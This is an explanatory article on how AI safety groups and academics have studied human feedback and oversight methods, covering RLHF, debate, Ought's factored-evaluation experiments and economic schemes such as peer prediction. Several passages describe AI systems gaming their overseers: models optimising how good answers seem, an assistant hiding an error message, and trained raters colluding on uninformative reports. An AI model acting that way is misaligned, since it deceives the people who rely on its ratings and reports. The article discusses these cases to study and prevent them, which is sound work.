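# Collaboration between AI safety organisations and academic researchers on human feedback and evaluation methods

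## Why judging AI systems is partly a question about people

Developers of AI systems rely on people's ratings both to train the systems and to test them. Psychologists and economists have long studied how well people judge and what makes them judge honestly. Since about 2018, AI safety organisations and academic researchers have collaborated, mostly on a small scale, to apply this knowledge to human feedback and evaluation methods for AI. The organisations include companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the non-profit research group Ought, and the government-run UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They share an interest in alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, but have disagreed about how much academics can help with it.

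### Training a model on people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) on human ratings. Developers use it because they want the model to write better answers but have no formula for "better". They train a second model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

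This takes three steps. In the first, the language model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks one. Comparing answers is usually easier than scoring them or writing one. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different AI system, and asks which is better. People who can't write a good poem or score one out of ten can often still choose between two.

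Next, a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The usual assumption, according to the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in the 1950s for ranking things from paired comparisons. Each answer gets a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

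P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A rater is equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and has about an 88% chance of preferring an answer that leads by two points. Training sets the scores so that the formula fits the raters' choices. Finally, the developer uses the reward model to adjust the language model, so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less.

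The raters are this procedure's only check on correctness. The reward model will favour right answers if the raters can recognise them, and otherwise it will favour whatever persuades the raters. In *Writeup*, their account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist to answer physics questions and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has no reason to work hard on a point the layperson can't check, and some reason to give a wrong answer if it is more convincing. The same thing had already happened in an OpenAI experiment, where an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the flat video clip the human evaluator was watching.

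In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), an interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Scott Emmons distinguishes how well a system does from how well it seems to do, given what the human can observe. RLHF optimises how well it seems to do. Compared with the behaviour that would truly be best, the resulting behaviour looks better to the human, who also overestimates it by more, an error Emmons calls "inflation". A simple example would be a coding assistant that fails to install a program and then suppresses the error message.

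Collecting more ratings doesn't necessarily correct for human error. Raters' random mistakes tend to cancel out over a large sample, but an error that most raters share remains, and training pushes the model towards the answers that trigger it. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda addressed to academics, lists sources of such systematic error, including limited attention, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots.

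### Now that models do much of the rating

AI systems have since taken over a large share of the rating, but people still do some of it. In Lambert's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, a lecture that covers work up to 2026, feedback from AI is the default. Cost explains much of this. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs $1 to $10 or more, while the equivalent from a model costs less than a cent. But Lambert also reports that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that benchmarks still need grounding in human judgement. A rule of thumb in the field is that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, while AI ratings are consistent but have biases that training then builds in. Some recent work therefore sends the hard cases to people and the rest to models. Anthropic's September 2026 report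 on the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" among the jobs the company gives to crowd workers.

Evaluation shows this dependence on people even more clearly. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI systems on realistic professional tasks, experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Newer models may well match the experts more closely than that grader did, but they would still be checked against expert judgment, which on this evidence is itself inconsistent.

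Checking a machine judge against human judgements is of little use if those judgements are bad. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues this using the survey-research concept of a "non-attitude", an answer that someone gives on request without holding any view on the matter. A model that reproduces people's non-attitudes will score high on agreement, but that score won't show that it judges well.

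### Scalable oversight

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by what a human supervisor can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are other tasks a person can't perform but can recognise when done well, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, and RLHF suits these. For the rest, a person can't reliably tell good work from bad even after seeing it. Scalable oversight refers to methods for correctly judging AI work that is too hard for an unaided person to judge. Code is an everyday example, because a rater often can't tell from reading a program whether it will run properly. These methods generally reduce a hard judgement to easier ones that people can get right.

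In debate, one early proposal, two AI debaters each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner the debater who gave the most useful true information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge didn't need to know about the passport or the express service beforehand, because each debater had a reason to bring up what the other left out. The method depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

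Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge can't count them, but Alice must also say how many fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the figure for one of the halves must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. In the formal version, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in a very large class (PSPACE) by watching ideal debaters. If the judge only checked single answers, it could settle problems in NP, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier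 that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The experiment involved no people, though, and the formal result assumes ideal debaters, which don't exist. OpenAI conceded in its announcement of the method, *AI safety via debate* (2018), that humans "might simply be poor judges", even of the simplest disputed facts.

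In the other early proposal, iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, has copies of an AI model answer them, and combines the results. Developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model becomes the helper in the next round. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* applies the idea to judging answers, under the name factored evaluation. For example, two experts disagree about whether you should have laser eye surgery, and you can't tell who is right, or even which of two lists of relevant factors is better. But you can read ten online posts about the operation and check which expert has reported their contents correctly. Answers to small questions like that let you judge the lists, and the better list helps you judge the recommendation. It is still unclear whether most hard questions can be divided this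 neatly, and whether people can combine the answers without losing something.

### The missing answer key

Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the people or systems being judged. A developer who has it has little need for a judge, because they can run a program against its tests, or compare a sum with the known result, and reward the model directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that AI systems have done best in areas where ground truth is available, and lag behind in creative writing and the design of scientific experiments.

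Without ground truth, there is nothing to train on except somebody's judgement. A second difficulty, which is easier to overlook, is that there is no way to find out whether a method for improving that judgement has worked. After a hundred debates about whether some welfare reform would reduce poverty, the judges might feel confident and mostly agree, but the transcripts alone wouldn't show whether they were mostly right or mostly fooled.

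Researchers get round this by using questions to which they know the answer and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Ought had judges decide between answers about an article they had never read, and Barnes and colleagues used physics puzzles that confuse most people. Elasky and colleagues chose coding and logic problems so that they could check each verdict. A method that works where somebody knows the answer may not work where nobody does, and Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that their own result extends to such areas.

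### What the academics bring

Experimental psychologists and cognitive scientists study how people judge, and they could already run experiments on many of the questions on AISI's list. These include whether a hesitant rater's choice should count for less, and whether raters do better with more time or after talking to each other. Another is whether people ignore an AI assistant that points out possible flaws or follow it uncritically. For debate, the most worrying finding is probably belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion. Irving and colleagues themselves raised the concern that a debater who opens with a falsehood the judge already believes may be very hard to defeat.

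Economists treat the physicist's case as a question of pay. Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules under which self-interested people produce a wanted result. Part of it, including peer prediction, tries to reward honest reports even where nobody can check them. The existing theory doesn't always apply to AI. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* cites a 2015 theorem by Gabriel Carroll, under which an employer who doesn't know what a worker is able to do should pay a fixed share of the output. The theorem assumes that the worker can't do the employer severe harm, which one can't assume of a capable AI system. A developer can also use training to change what the system is trying to get, which employers in economic models usually can't do with workers.

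Raters sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake, and pooling their answers should then help. But if sixty raters like blunt advice and forty like gentle advice, nobody is wrong, and a single reward model trained on all their choices will tend to favour bluntness for everyone. Social choice theory, the study of rules for combining many people's preferences into one decision, covers such conflicts and what people lose when each rule overrides them.

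### Five ways of working together

An AI organisation that wants this knowledge can get it in several ways, which differ mainly in who picks the question and who controls the results. It can hire the academic, as OpenAI proposed in a 2019 essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell. The new employee works full time on the organisation's problems and normally needs its permission to publish. It can instead consult the academic, who stays at the university and gives advice, perhaps a few hours on the design of an experiment, and outsiders may never hear of it. Or the two can co-author a paper. Both sides then do part of the research and put their names to it, so the project has to interest an academic journal or conference as well as the organisation.

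When an organisation funds research, it chooses among proposals and pays, and the academic then runs the study at the university. A company can also supply data or model access, such as records of real conversations or a version of a model that the public can't use. This may cost the company very little and can make possible a study that grant money alone could not, but the company decides what to release and can stop sharing it. In practice, these forms of collaboration overlap. AISI has made grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, and also offers grant recipients computing power, credits for using commercial models and an alignment researcher to talk to.

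## Ought, 2018–2022: an alignment group asked why it was not working with academics

Ought was a small non-profit in San Francisco that wanted to make machine learning useful for open-ended questions, such as whether to have an operation or which policies would slow climate change. By mid-2019 it was spending about $1 million a year. Its founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had been a researcher in Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, so Ought had academic contacts. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, gave Ought $525,000 in 2018. It saw Ought's affiliation with Stanford's Noah Goodman as an advantage because it would help Ought attract staff and money. But Open Philanthropy didn't expect many academic publications and would treat any as a bonus. Renewal would depend mainly on research progress that impressed Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers. One of those advisers, Paul Christiano,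 was also a donor to Ought and sat on its board. Ought therefore had little financial reason to produce work that a journal would accept.

Ought had already tried one academic collaboration, which went badly. It worked with researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then part of the University of Oxford, to study whether a model trained mostly on people's quick guesses could predict the judgements they would reach after long thought. Participants in an online experiment estimated the probability that a statement about politics, or a rough numerical estimate, was true, then estimated it again with more time to think. Two of the researchers tried to predict the slow answers by hand and did about as well as a simple model, which suggests that there was little in the data to find. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) for July described the project as "a large amount of labor for relatively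 little scientific gain". The labor included about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time. Ought planned to explain the purpose of its next project to new collaborators more thoroughly, and to decide every month whether to continue, change course or stop.

Ought still wanted to work with academics after this. In December 2018 it circulated a list of projects it would be happy to work on with them, and offered to host visitors. One visitor, William Saunders, a student at the University of Toronto, joined Ought as a research intern in May 2019 and later led its machine learning projects.

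### How the experiments worked

Ought tested factored cognition, the idea that people could solve a hard problem in small pieces without anyone needing to see the whole. Its first group experiments were seven one-hour online sessions in late 2018, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (another alignment non-profit) and similar organisations. Participants mostly worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test, generally with 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that took one person five to ten minutes took a group at least an hour or two, according to Ought's *Progress update* (2018) for December.

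In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, which splits up only the judging of answers. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Factored evaluation also suited machine learning better, because a choice between two answers can serve as a reward signal, while a demonstration shows only one good way to behave.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the rules of a typical experiment. A judge has to decide what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thinks of an album, but may read no more than 650 characters. Two experts have read the whole review. One answers honestly, and the other gives a plausible wrong answer. The judge can ask up to six questions before choosing between them. Neither expert can misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appears in it, so the judge has some reliable evidence. Each of the judge's questions also gets one honest and one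 malicious answer, and a different judge has to choose between them under the same limits. This continues until a judge can choose without asking more questions.

In the 2019 talk on delegating cognitive work, Stuhlmüller used an example from an article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The question is whether the plan could have worked. One answer is that it had fundamental problems, and the other is that it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. A judge who hasn't read the article can't tell which is right, so the judge asks for the best argument that the plan could have worked, and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from pykrete. When the judge asks how strong that argument is, somebody objects that the presenters doubted the method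 would work at full scale. One judge can then consider whether such a doubt would defeat the argument, and another whether the presenters really had it. The second question is easy, because one expert quotes the passage where the presenters express the doubt, and the other can only quote a remark about pykrete being bulletproof.

During 2019 Ought moved from volunteers to contractors paid $25 an hour. They worked remotely at any time of day, and Ought hoped each would work 5 to 20 hours a week for several months. It expected language skills to matter more than mathematical ones. So many people applied that it had to take down the advertisement temporarily. By October more than 60 participants were working over 150 hours a week in total, according to *Progress Update October 2019* (2019). Ought wanted to know how consistently the judges picked the honest answer, even when the malicious expert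 was very strong.

Stuhlmüller called the underlying task a mechanism design problem. If experts care only about the score you give their answers, the task is to find rules that make them as helpful as experts who care about you. The experiments didn't fully reproduce this situation, because malicious experts earned a reward for fooling the judge, while honest experts were only told to be accurate. When someone in the audience asked about this, Stuhlmüller replied that Ought planned to reward honesty in the long run but for the moment relied "on participants just doing the right thing". The experiments could therefore show whether a judge recognises the truth when an expert offers it, but not whether a selfish expert would choose to offer it.

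### The question under Christiano's post

In July 2019 Christiano published a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion about alignment takes place, recommending Ought to donors, web developers and possible participants. He described designing an objective that gives experts a reason to reveal what they know as a critical step in alignment. A commenter replied that this also seemed crucial to nearly all institution design, and assumed that there was already a large literature on it and that scientists had run experiments. The commenter had taken a quick look at Ought's website without finding references to any existing literature, and asked whether Ought planned to collaborate with academics.

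The person who replied acknowledged that economists have written a great deal about principal–agent problems, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) with different interests, but argued that this work usually assumes the principal can discover the truth or see how a decision turned out, perhaps only partly or at some cost. Economists then ask how best to tie rewards to what the principal can see. The assumption more or less fits a company that wants to make a profit, since it eventually finds out whether it has, but doesn't fit a question whose answer is never revealed.

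The replier knew of no economic work on situations without external ground truth except negative results, which economists prove to justify making some other assumption. The replier thought this was probably because the subject is "a huge mess" and hard to fit into the field's usual frameworks, so there probably wasn't much that Ought could use. This was one person's impression of a very large literature. Peer prediction, which tries to reward honest reports without ground truth, is an obvious place to look for exceptions.

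Even without a theory, Ought might have learned from existing institutions, since people delegate work they can't check all the time. The replier thought that in practice institutions basically always rest on at least one of three conditions:

- There are some trusted experts, or the principal understands the area.
- Somebody trusted can at least follow an expert's reasoning once the expert has explained it adequately.
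- Somebody can monitor outcomes and see what works in the end.

A hospital's managers, for example, may trust a senior surgeon's opinion of a junior one, a jury may follow an expert witness's explanation, and an investor can look at returns. The replier didn't know of any institutions that do well when all three conditions fail, and thought those that do tolerably today would probably break down quickly with powerful AI. Stuhlmüller's talk suggests why. The results of a charity's health programme may take ten years to arrive and still be hard to interpret, and the experts' reasoning is hard to check because people delegate to experts who know more than they do. The replier thought a better understanding of all this might improve today's institutions, but expected more from work directly on those institutions and their particular failures.

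The reply also made a large concession about cases where there is a ground truth but monitoring is expensive, and where the principal has a pool of risk-averse experts, some of them malicious. The replier believed, with less confidence, that economists hadn't fully answered the questions such cases raise, but thought they would have things to say, and that someone would need to talk to the relevant experts to find out. These cases are close to Ought's experiments, in which the review contained the answer and the 650-character limit stood in for the effort of reading it. So even if the replier was right about the eventual problem with powerful AI, Ought had a reason to ask economists about the experiments it was running in 2019.

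The reply covered only economics, although the commenter had asked about science in general. It omitted the psychology of judgement, which turned out to be closer to Ought's difficulties. It also left open whether Ought planned to collaborate.

Ought had a more practical defence of working on a small scale with people who already knew the research. In another online exchange, from around the time of the switch to factored evaluation, its representative argued that it is easy to do busywork without learning anything about the question you care about. The representative said that the experiments so far had been a way to get good feedback on the set-up, which was changing a lot from week to week, and that scaling up any earlier would have been a mistake. Stuhlmüller estimated that it had taken about six months of iteration to arrive at the set-up of mid-2019. Academics usually want a stable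 design before they collect data for publication, so this is a decent reason not to begin a joint study with a university. It is a weak reason not to ask for advice, though, because advice is most useful while the design can still change.

By October 2019 Ought had assembled a review board of ten academics to advise it, including professors at Stanford, Harvard, Berkeley and the Wharton business school. It hoped they would make its experiments more rigorous and give the research a wider reach. Ought didn't connect the board with the commenter's question. It had chosen the members for their judgement about experimentation, so they may not have been able to say whether economists had solved the incentive problem.

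### What the experiments yielded

At that point Ought hadn't shown that factored evaluation worked reliably. It had expected good strategies for questioning the experts to emerge as participants played to win, but found that many of the strategies they tried suited only the rules of this game and Pitchfork reviews. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a text, which could let the malicious expert win. The chains of questions also grew very long. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought responded by letting the two experts agree on a single line of questioning. It also decided that its own staff would devise the strategies and test them one layer at a time.

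Ought's next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), was simpler and replaced the live questioning with arguments that experts had written in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of smaller claims, each with supporting quotations, and a different expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Judges saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold, with at least four people judging each step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

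Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. It cared most about not accepting false claims, so the results below use the cut-offs that maximised the number of true claims accepted while keeping at least 80% of all accepted claims true.

| What judges saw | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Share of all verdicts that were correct |
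|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% (only two accepted) | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| One step of an argument with smaller claims | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, so the quotations and arguments evidently helped. But Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and other choices gave much worse results. At one fairly natural setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true and 59% of all verdicts were correct, when rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The comparison between the last two rows matters most for factored evaluation, which depends on further splitting to let a weak judge handle harder questions. With about 50 arguments, the sampling error on each accuracy figure is roughly 13 percentage points either way, so a four-point gap is very weak evidence of a difference. Ought concluded that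 its results didn't show whether the extra layer made a difference.

Much of the trouble came from how people judge. Judges gave widely different probabilities for the same step, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for claims that an expert had written to be false. Ought examined the nine false claims that the method had accepted at the 59% setting. In eight cases, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points showed that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was glad because of the politics. The reviewer was actually glad about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could answer only with quotations from the review,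 and had no passage to quote for something the reviewer hadn't written.

Ought was open about the study's weaknesses. Its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and the arguments. It didn't register its analysis in advance, it adjusted the judges' instructions along the way, and many participants judged several steps of the same argument. An experimental psychologist would have recognised these problems, and one might have expected the review board to catch some of them, but Ought's account of the study doesn't mention the board. The study had some academic involvement through Owain Evans, one of its five researchers, who had worked on the earlier project with Oxford. But Evans was already part of the alignment field and sat on Ought's board of directors.

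### The turn to Elicit

Ought had hoped to move on to deeper arguments and much longer texts. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) was a LessWrong post linking to the results. Forum member Wei Dai later asked in the comments whether it was the final update, since the experiments didn't seem very conclusive and no others had appeared. Ought had finished the factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, which began as a forecasting tool and later became an AI research assistant for finding and reviewing scientific papers.

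Ought explained the change in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. In the early experiments, choosing the right task was about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, the team often couldn't tell whether the mechanism was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. The findings also seemed to depend heavily on the task, so they were unlikely to hold in real use. Elicit gave Ought a definite use to plan for and people who wanted the results. About 45,000 people had tried it by then, and some 10,000 used it each month.

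Elicit still split questions into smaller ones. To find out whether a medical study was double-blind, it might check whether the participants knew which treatment they were getting, then whether there was a placebo, and eventually whether a particular paragraph mentions one. But Elicit had no malicious expert trying to mislead a judge, so its success wouldn't answer the question the earlier experiments were designed to test.

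In the same session someone asked whether Ought was collaborating with other research organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Ought's chief operating officer, posting as jungofthewon, replied "Nothing formal at the moment," but added that Ought closely studied a lot of independent researchers in the movement. Ought had previously worked closely with several organisations, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. The question covered only organisations in the movement, so Ought may have had other university contacts. Asked who was still researching factored cognition, Ought named Sam Bowman at New York University, Alex Gray at OpenAI and Jonathan Uesato at DeepMind as people interested in working on it.

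## What economists knew about rewarding answers nobody can check

By 2019, researchers had been publishing schemes for rewarding experts without ground truth for about fifteen years. The person who answered the LessWrong commenter that year knew of no economic work on the problem except negative results. Economists had also studied since the 1980s what a poorly informed judge can learn from two advocates who want opposite verdicts, which is close to the situation in AI debate.

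### Paying raters for what their reports predict

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004, published in *Management Science* in 2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed a way to pay for honest opinions "when independent, objective outcomes are not available". They had in mind buyers rating sellers on eBay, diners rating restaurants, and academics reviewing each other's papers. These raters may not bother to form a careful opinion, because the effort mostly benefits other people. They may also shade their opinion to be kind or avoid retaliation.

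Paying raters when they agree with each other is an obvious remedy, but it can punish honesty. If an eBay seller has an excellent record, a buyer who has a bad experience will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied. If buyers are paid for matching the next report, this buyer does better by hiding the bad experience.

Miller and colleagues' method, peer prediction, pays for something slightly different. The organiser takes one rater's report and works out how likely it makes each possible report from a second rater. The first rater's payment depends on how much probability this calculation gave to what the second rater actually reported. In the simplest version:

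score = ln g(second rater's report | first rater's report)

Here *g* is the probability of the second report given the first. The score is always negative, but the organiser can multiply it by a positive constant and add a fixed sum without changing which report pays best. Two other formulas also work. The quadratic score is 2*g* for the report that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of *g* for every possible report. The spherical score is *g* for the report that occurred, divided by the square root of that sum. All three are proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by giving their true probabilities. The raters don't have to forecast anything, because the organiser turns their reports into forecasts.

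In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of raters and a bad one pleases 45%. A displeased rater still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next rater will be pleased, and so would lie if paid for agreeing. Under the logarithmic score, reporting displeasure earns −0.69 on average and pretending to be pleased earns −0.75.

The method assumes that raters and the organiser share the same prior beliefs about how good products tend to be and how often products of each quality please people. It also assumes that raters form their impressions independently, that different impressions lead them to expect different things of other raters, and that they care only about their average payment. Even then, honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning it is each rater's best choice provided the others are honest too.

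### A pair of raters who always say "high"

Suppose two people rate an AI system's answers, half of which are good. Each rater gets an impression of "high" or "low" quality that is right 80% of the time. A rater who sees "high" thinks there is an 80% chance that the answer is good, and so expects the other rater to report "high" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the other rater is honest, the first can expect these scores:

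honest report: 0.68 ln 0.68 + 0.32 ln 0.32 ≈ −0.63

false report: 0.68 ln 0.32 + 0.32 ln 0.68 ≈ −0.90

Honesty clearly scores better. But if both raters say "high" whatever they see, each scores ln 0.68 ≈ −0.39. Neither gains by switching, since a rater who says "low" while the other says "high" scores only ln 0.32 ≈ −1.14. Always saying "high" is therefore also an equilibrium, and it scores higher than honesty while revealing nothing about what the raters saw.

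The scheme looks even worse when reading the answers takes effort. In this example the score has only two possible values, so the scheme amounts to a bonus for matching. A rater who reads the answers matches an honest partner 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who guesses. If a rater values the effort of reading at 10 cents, the bonus has to be at least 10 / 0.18 ≈ 56 cents to make reading worthwhile. With that bonus, two honest raters each earn about 38 cents on average, or 28 cents after subtracting their effort. Two raters who always say "high" each earn 56 cents without reading anything.

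Strangers on a crowdwork site may never settle on such a strategy, but AI systems are more likely to. If a developer trains several models on the score, training will reinforce whatever scores highest, so the models can arrive at the strategy without agreeing on it.

Miller and colleagues knew that raters might collude. They suggested choosing the second rater at random after the reports are in, and funding each rater's payment by charging another, so that the raters can't all make money together, though they could still all save the effort of reading. As a last resort, the organiser could look for suspicious patterns and hire an outside expert to examine the product. But the LessWrong replier thought there would be no trusted expert. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms* more modestly suggests including one participant whom everyone knows to be scrupulously honest, which gives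 the others a reason to expect the truth from each other.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction needs an organiser who knows the raters' prior beliefs. An online shop can estimate them from past ratings, but for a new kind of question there may be no such record. Drazen Prelec, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a method in *Science* in 2004 that avoids this requirement, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of other people will give each possible answer. The score has two parts:

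score = ln(actual share giving your answer / average predicted share) + α × Σ (actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share))

The sum runs over all the possible answers, the average is a geometric mean, and α is a positive weight chosen by the organiser. The first part rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions. The method rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. So, on average, your true opinion is the answer whose popularity you should expect the crowd to underestimate. The method still assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs, and Prelec's proof is for a very large crowd.

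Suppose a large crowd rates a good answer in the example above, so that 80% say "high". The raters who saw "high" predict that 68% will say "high", and the others predict 32%, which gives a geometric mean of about 58.5%. Saying "high" then scores ln(0.80 / 0.585) ≈ 0.31 on the first part, and saying "low" scores about −0.62. A rater who sees "high" can't be sure the answer is good, so their expected score is about +0.13 for honesty and −0.43 for lying.

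The truth serum can favour a minority answer. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, while those who know it is Harrisburg often also know how common the mistake is. If people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital and 60% say yes, but they predicted on average that 75% would, then "no" is more popular than expected, so the method favours it. In this way it can sometimes detect an error that most raters share, but only if some people know the truth and also expect others to get it wrong.

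Researchers have also applied the method in practice. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists projects on artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. A research agency of the US intelligence services funded the forecasting work. So there were positive answers to the LessWrong commenter's question about experiments.

### How well the later versions resist collusion

In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a fix for cases where people rate many items. Their rule pays two raters according to how often they match on the same item, minus how often their reports on different items match. Honest raters in the example match 68% of the time on the same item and 50% of the time on different items, so they earn 0.18. Raters who always say "high" match every time on both, so they earn nothing. The organiser can apply the rule without knowing anybody's prior beliefs.

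Raters could also agree without reading the answers by using a feature they can all see at a glance, such as length. The table compares average scores for the three rules, assuming that half the answers are long and that length is unrelated to quality.

| Rule | Everyone reads and is honest | Everyone always says "high" | Everyone says "high" to long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction, logarithmic score | −0.63 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
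| Truth serum, first part of the score | +0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Same-item matches minus different-item matches | +0.18 | 0 | +0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule stops raters from always giving the same report, but rewards a shared shortcut more than honest reading. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown made this point about peer prediction in 2016, and argued that an organiser who can check even a few items against the truth may do better to rely on those checks. The truth serum does well in the table because people who all use the shortcut will also predict its result, so the result isn't surprising. But it needs many raters for each item and extra predictions from each rater, which would be very expensive for a test like GDPval that already takes up a lot of experts' time. Under both repairs, raters who all report the exact opposite of what they see also score as well as if they were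 all honest.

*Collective Revelation*, a 2009 paper, proposed a mechanism meant to reward honesty and give better-informed experts more weight without "ground truth" observations, and presented it as the first to do all of this at once. Other researchers in the field had therefore stated the problem in almost the same terms as the replier a decade before the LessWrong exchange.

### What a judge can learn from two advocates

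Peer prediction rewards people who report on the same thing in parallel. Economists have a separate literature on people who argue against each other, as in debate.

Suppose you are buying a used car and the seller won't show you its repair record. If you know that the record exists and that the seller wants a high price, you should assume the worst. A seller with anything better than the worst record then has a reason to show it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that when the decision-maker is this sophisticated and well informed, competition between interested parties may be unnecessary. If the decision-maker is naive or doesn't know which facts matter, competition doesn't generally make up for this. But it can reduce or even remove the need for a knowledgeable, sceptical decision-maker if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed,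 as when a rival seller would tell you about the repairs.

This is close to what Irving and colleagues hoped for from debate 32 years later. The main difference is that Milgrom and Roberts's parties can hide evidence but can't fabricate it. Ought put its experts in the same position by banning misquotation. But its judges often overlooked missing evidence, whereas Milgrom and Roberts's sophisticated buyer would have asked why nobody had quoted it.

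Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why an organisation might hire two biased investigators instead of one fair one. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, set out the model. A decision-maker can move policy in direction A or direction B, or leave it alone. There may be evidence for A, for B, for both or for neither, and finding it takes effort that nobody can observe. A contract can't depend on the evidence, so the decision-maker can pay only according to the final decision. If a single investigator finds evidence on both sides, the two pieces cancel out and policy stays the same, as if the investigator had found nothing. After finding evidence for A, the investigator therefore has a reason not to look for evidence for B.

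Suppose each search costs $100 and has a 40% chance of finding something. To get one person to do both searches, the decision-maker would have to promise $1,250 for any change of policy, and would pay $600 on average for $200 of work. If the chance of success were 50% or more, no reward would be enough. With two advocates, the decision-maker only has to promise each about $417 if their own side wins. Each wins 24% of the time and so earns $100 on average, which just covers the cost of their search.

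In AI debate, a developer likewise rewards a debater when the judge picks its side, so this model gives a reason to prefer two debaters to one adviser. Beniers and colleagues add that if both advocates search at the same time over two periods, an advocate whose opponent has already found something may give up, and the decision-maker has to pay more to prevent this. Letting one side search first and then setting the other's reward based on what the first found costs less, but the decision takes longer.

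The closest match to AI debate is Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*. A listener has to choose between two outcomes. There are five relevant facts, each favouring one side, and the right outcome is the one that most of them favour. Two debaters know all five facts and always want opposite outcomes. The listener has time for only two arguments, and each argument consists of truthfully revealing one fact that supports the speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that lead to the fewest mistakes over the 32 possible combinations of facts:

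| Form of debate | Fewest mistakes, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater gives both arguments | 4 |
| Both debaters give one argument at the same time | 5 |
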